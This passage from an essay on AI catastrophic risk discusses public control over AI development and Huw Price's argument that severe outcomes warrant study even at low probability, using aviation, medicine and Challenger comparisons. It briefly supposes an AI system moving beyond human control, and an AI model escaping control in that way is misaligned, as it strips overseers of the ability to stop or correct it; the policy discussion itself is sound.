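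None of these arrangements would give each person the choice that an astronaut has. Representatives can make a decision that people can examine, oppose and reverse, which is about as much control as the public has over nuclear power or aviation. If the danger could kill everyone, reversing the decision would not help once the system is beyond control, so the government would have to keep a real ability to stop development before that point.

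### How small a danger deserves attention

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks all this is premature because the worst outcome is so unlikely.

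How much evidence people should demand depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Emergency doctors examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one person with a heart attack is so much worse than spending an hour on someone without one. Criminal courts require strong evidence before they convict, because they regard convicting an innocent person as worse than acquitting a guilty one.

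Price was answering an editorial in the journal *Nature*, which had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to the harms AI was already causing. He objects that the editors dismissed leading researchers' warnings without the expertise to be nearly certain the researchers were wrong, though he doesn't claim to know that a doomsday is likely. He compares the editors to the managers who overruled engineers' warnings about *Challenger*, when only seven lives were at stake. He also sees no need to choose between present and future harms, because governments can work on both.

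One objection is that anybody could hold society to ransom by inventing a terrible enough disaster. Price accepts this when the claimed probability is tiny, and says people then have to judge the expertise of whoever gives the warning. He thinks the objection doesn't apply to AI, because many experts' estimates of the risk are far from tiny.

His principle is most convincing as a rule about what to investigate. He goes further and suggests a limit on acceptable risk, taken from commercial aviation, which he estimates has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. He calls this a very crude upper bound for a technology that threatens the species. It is about 70,000 times stricter than the 0.7 percentage points at which a year's delay breaks even, because the aviation figure leaves out people who die while waiting. The principle also applies to the dangers of a pause, so a small chance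 that enforcing one would lead to permanent worldwide tyranny would deserve serious study.

Even sceptics have reason to accept the weaker rule. LeCun's upper limit of 0.01% is a thousand times Price's aviation figure. Someone who agrees with LeCun can reasonably refuse to delay AI by a year, since the break-even calculation supports this, but an assessment would delay it far less. NASA's managers thought deadly Moon germs were much less likely than 0.01%, and Congress still paid for a laboratory to look for them.
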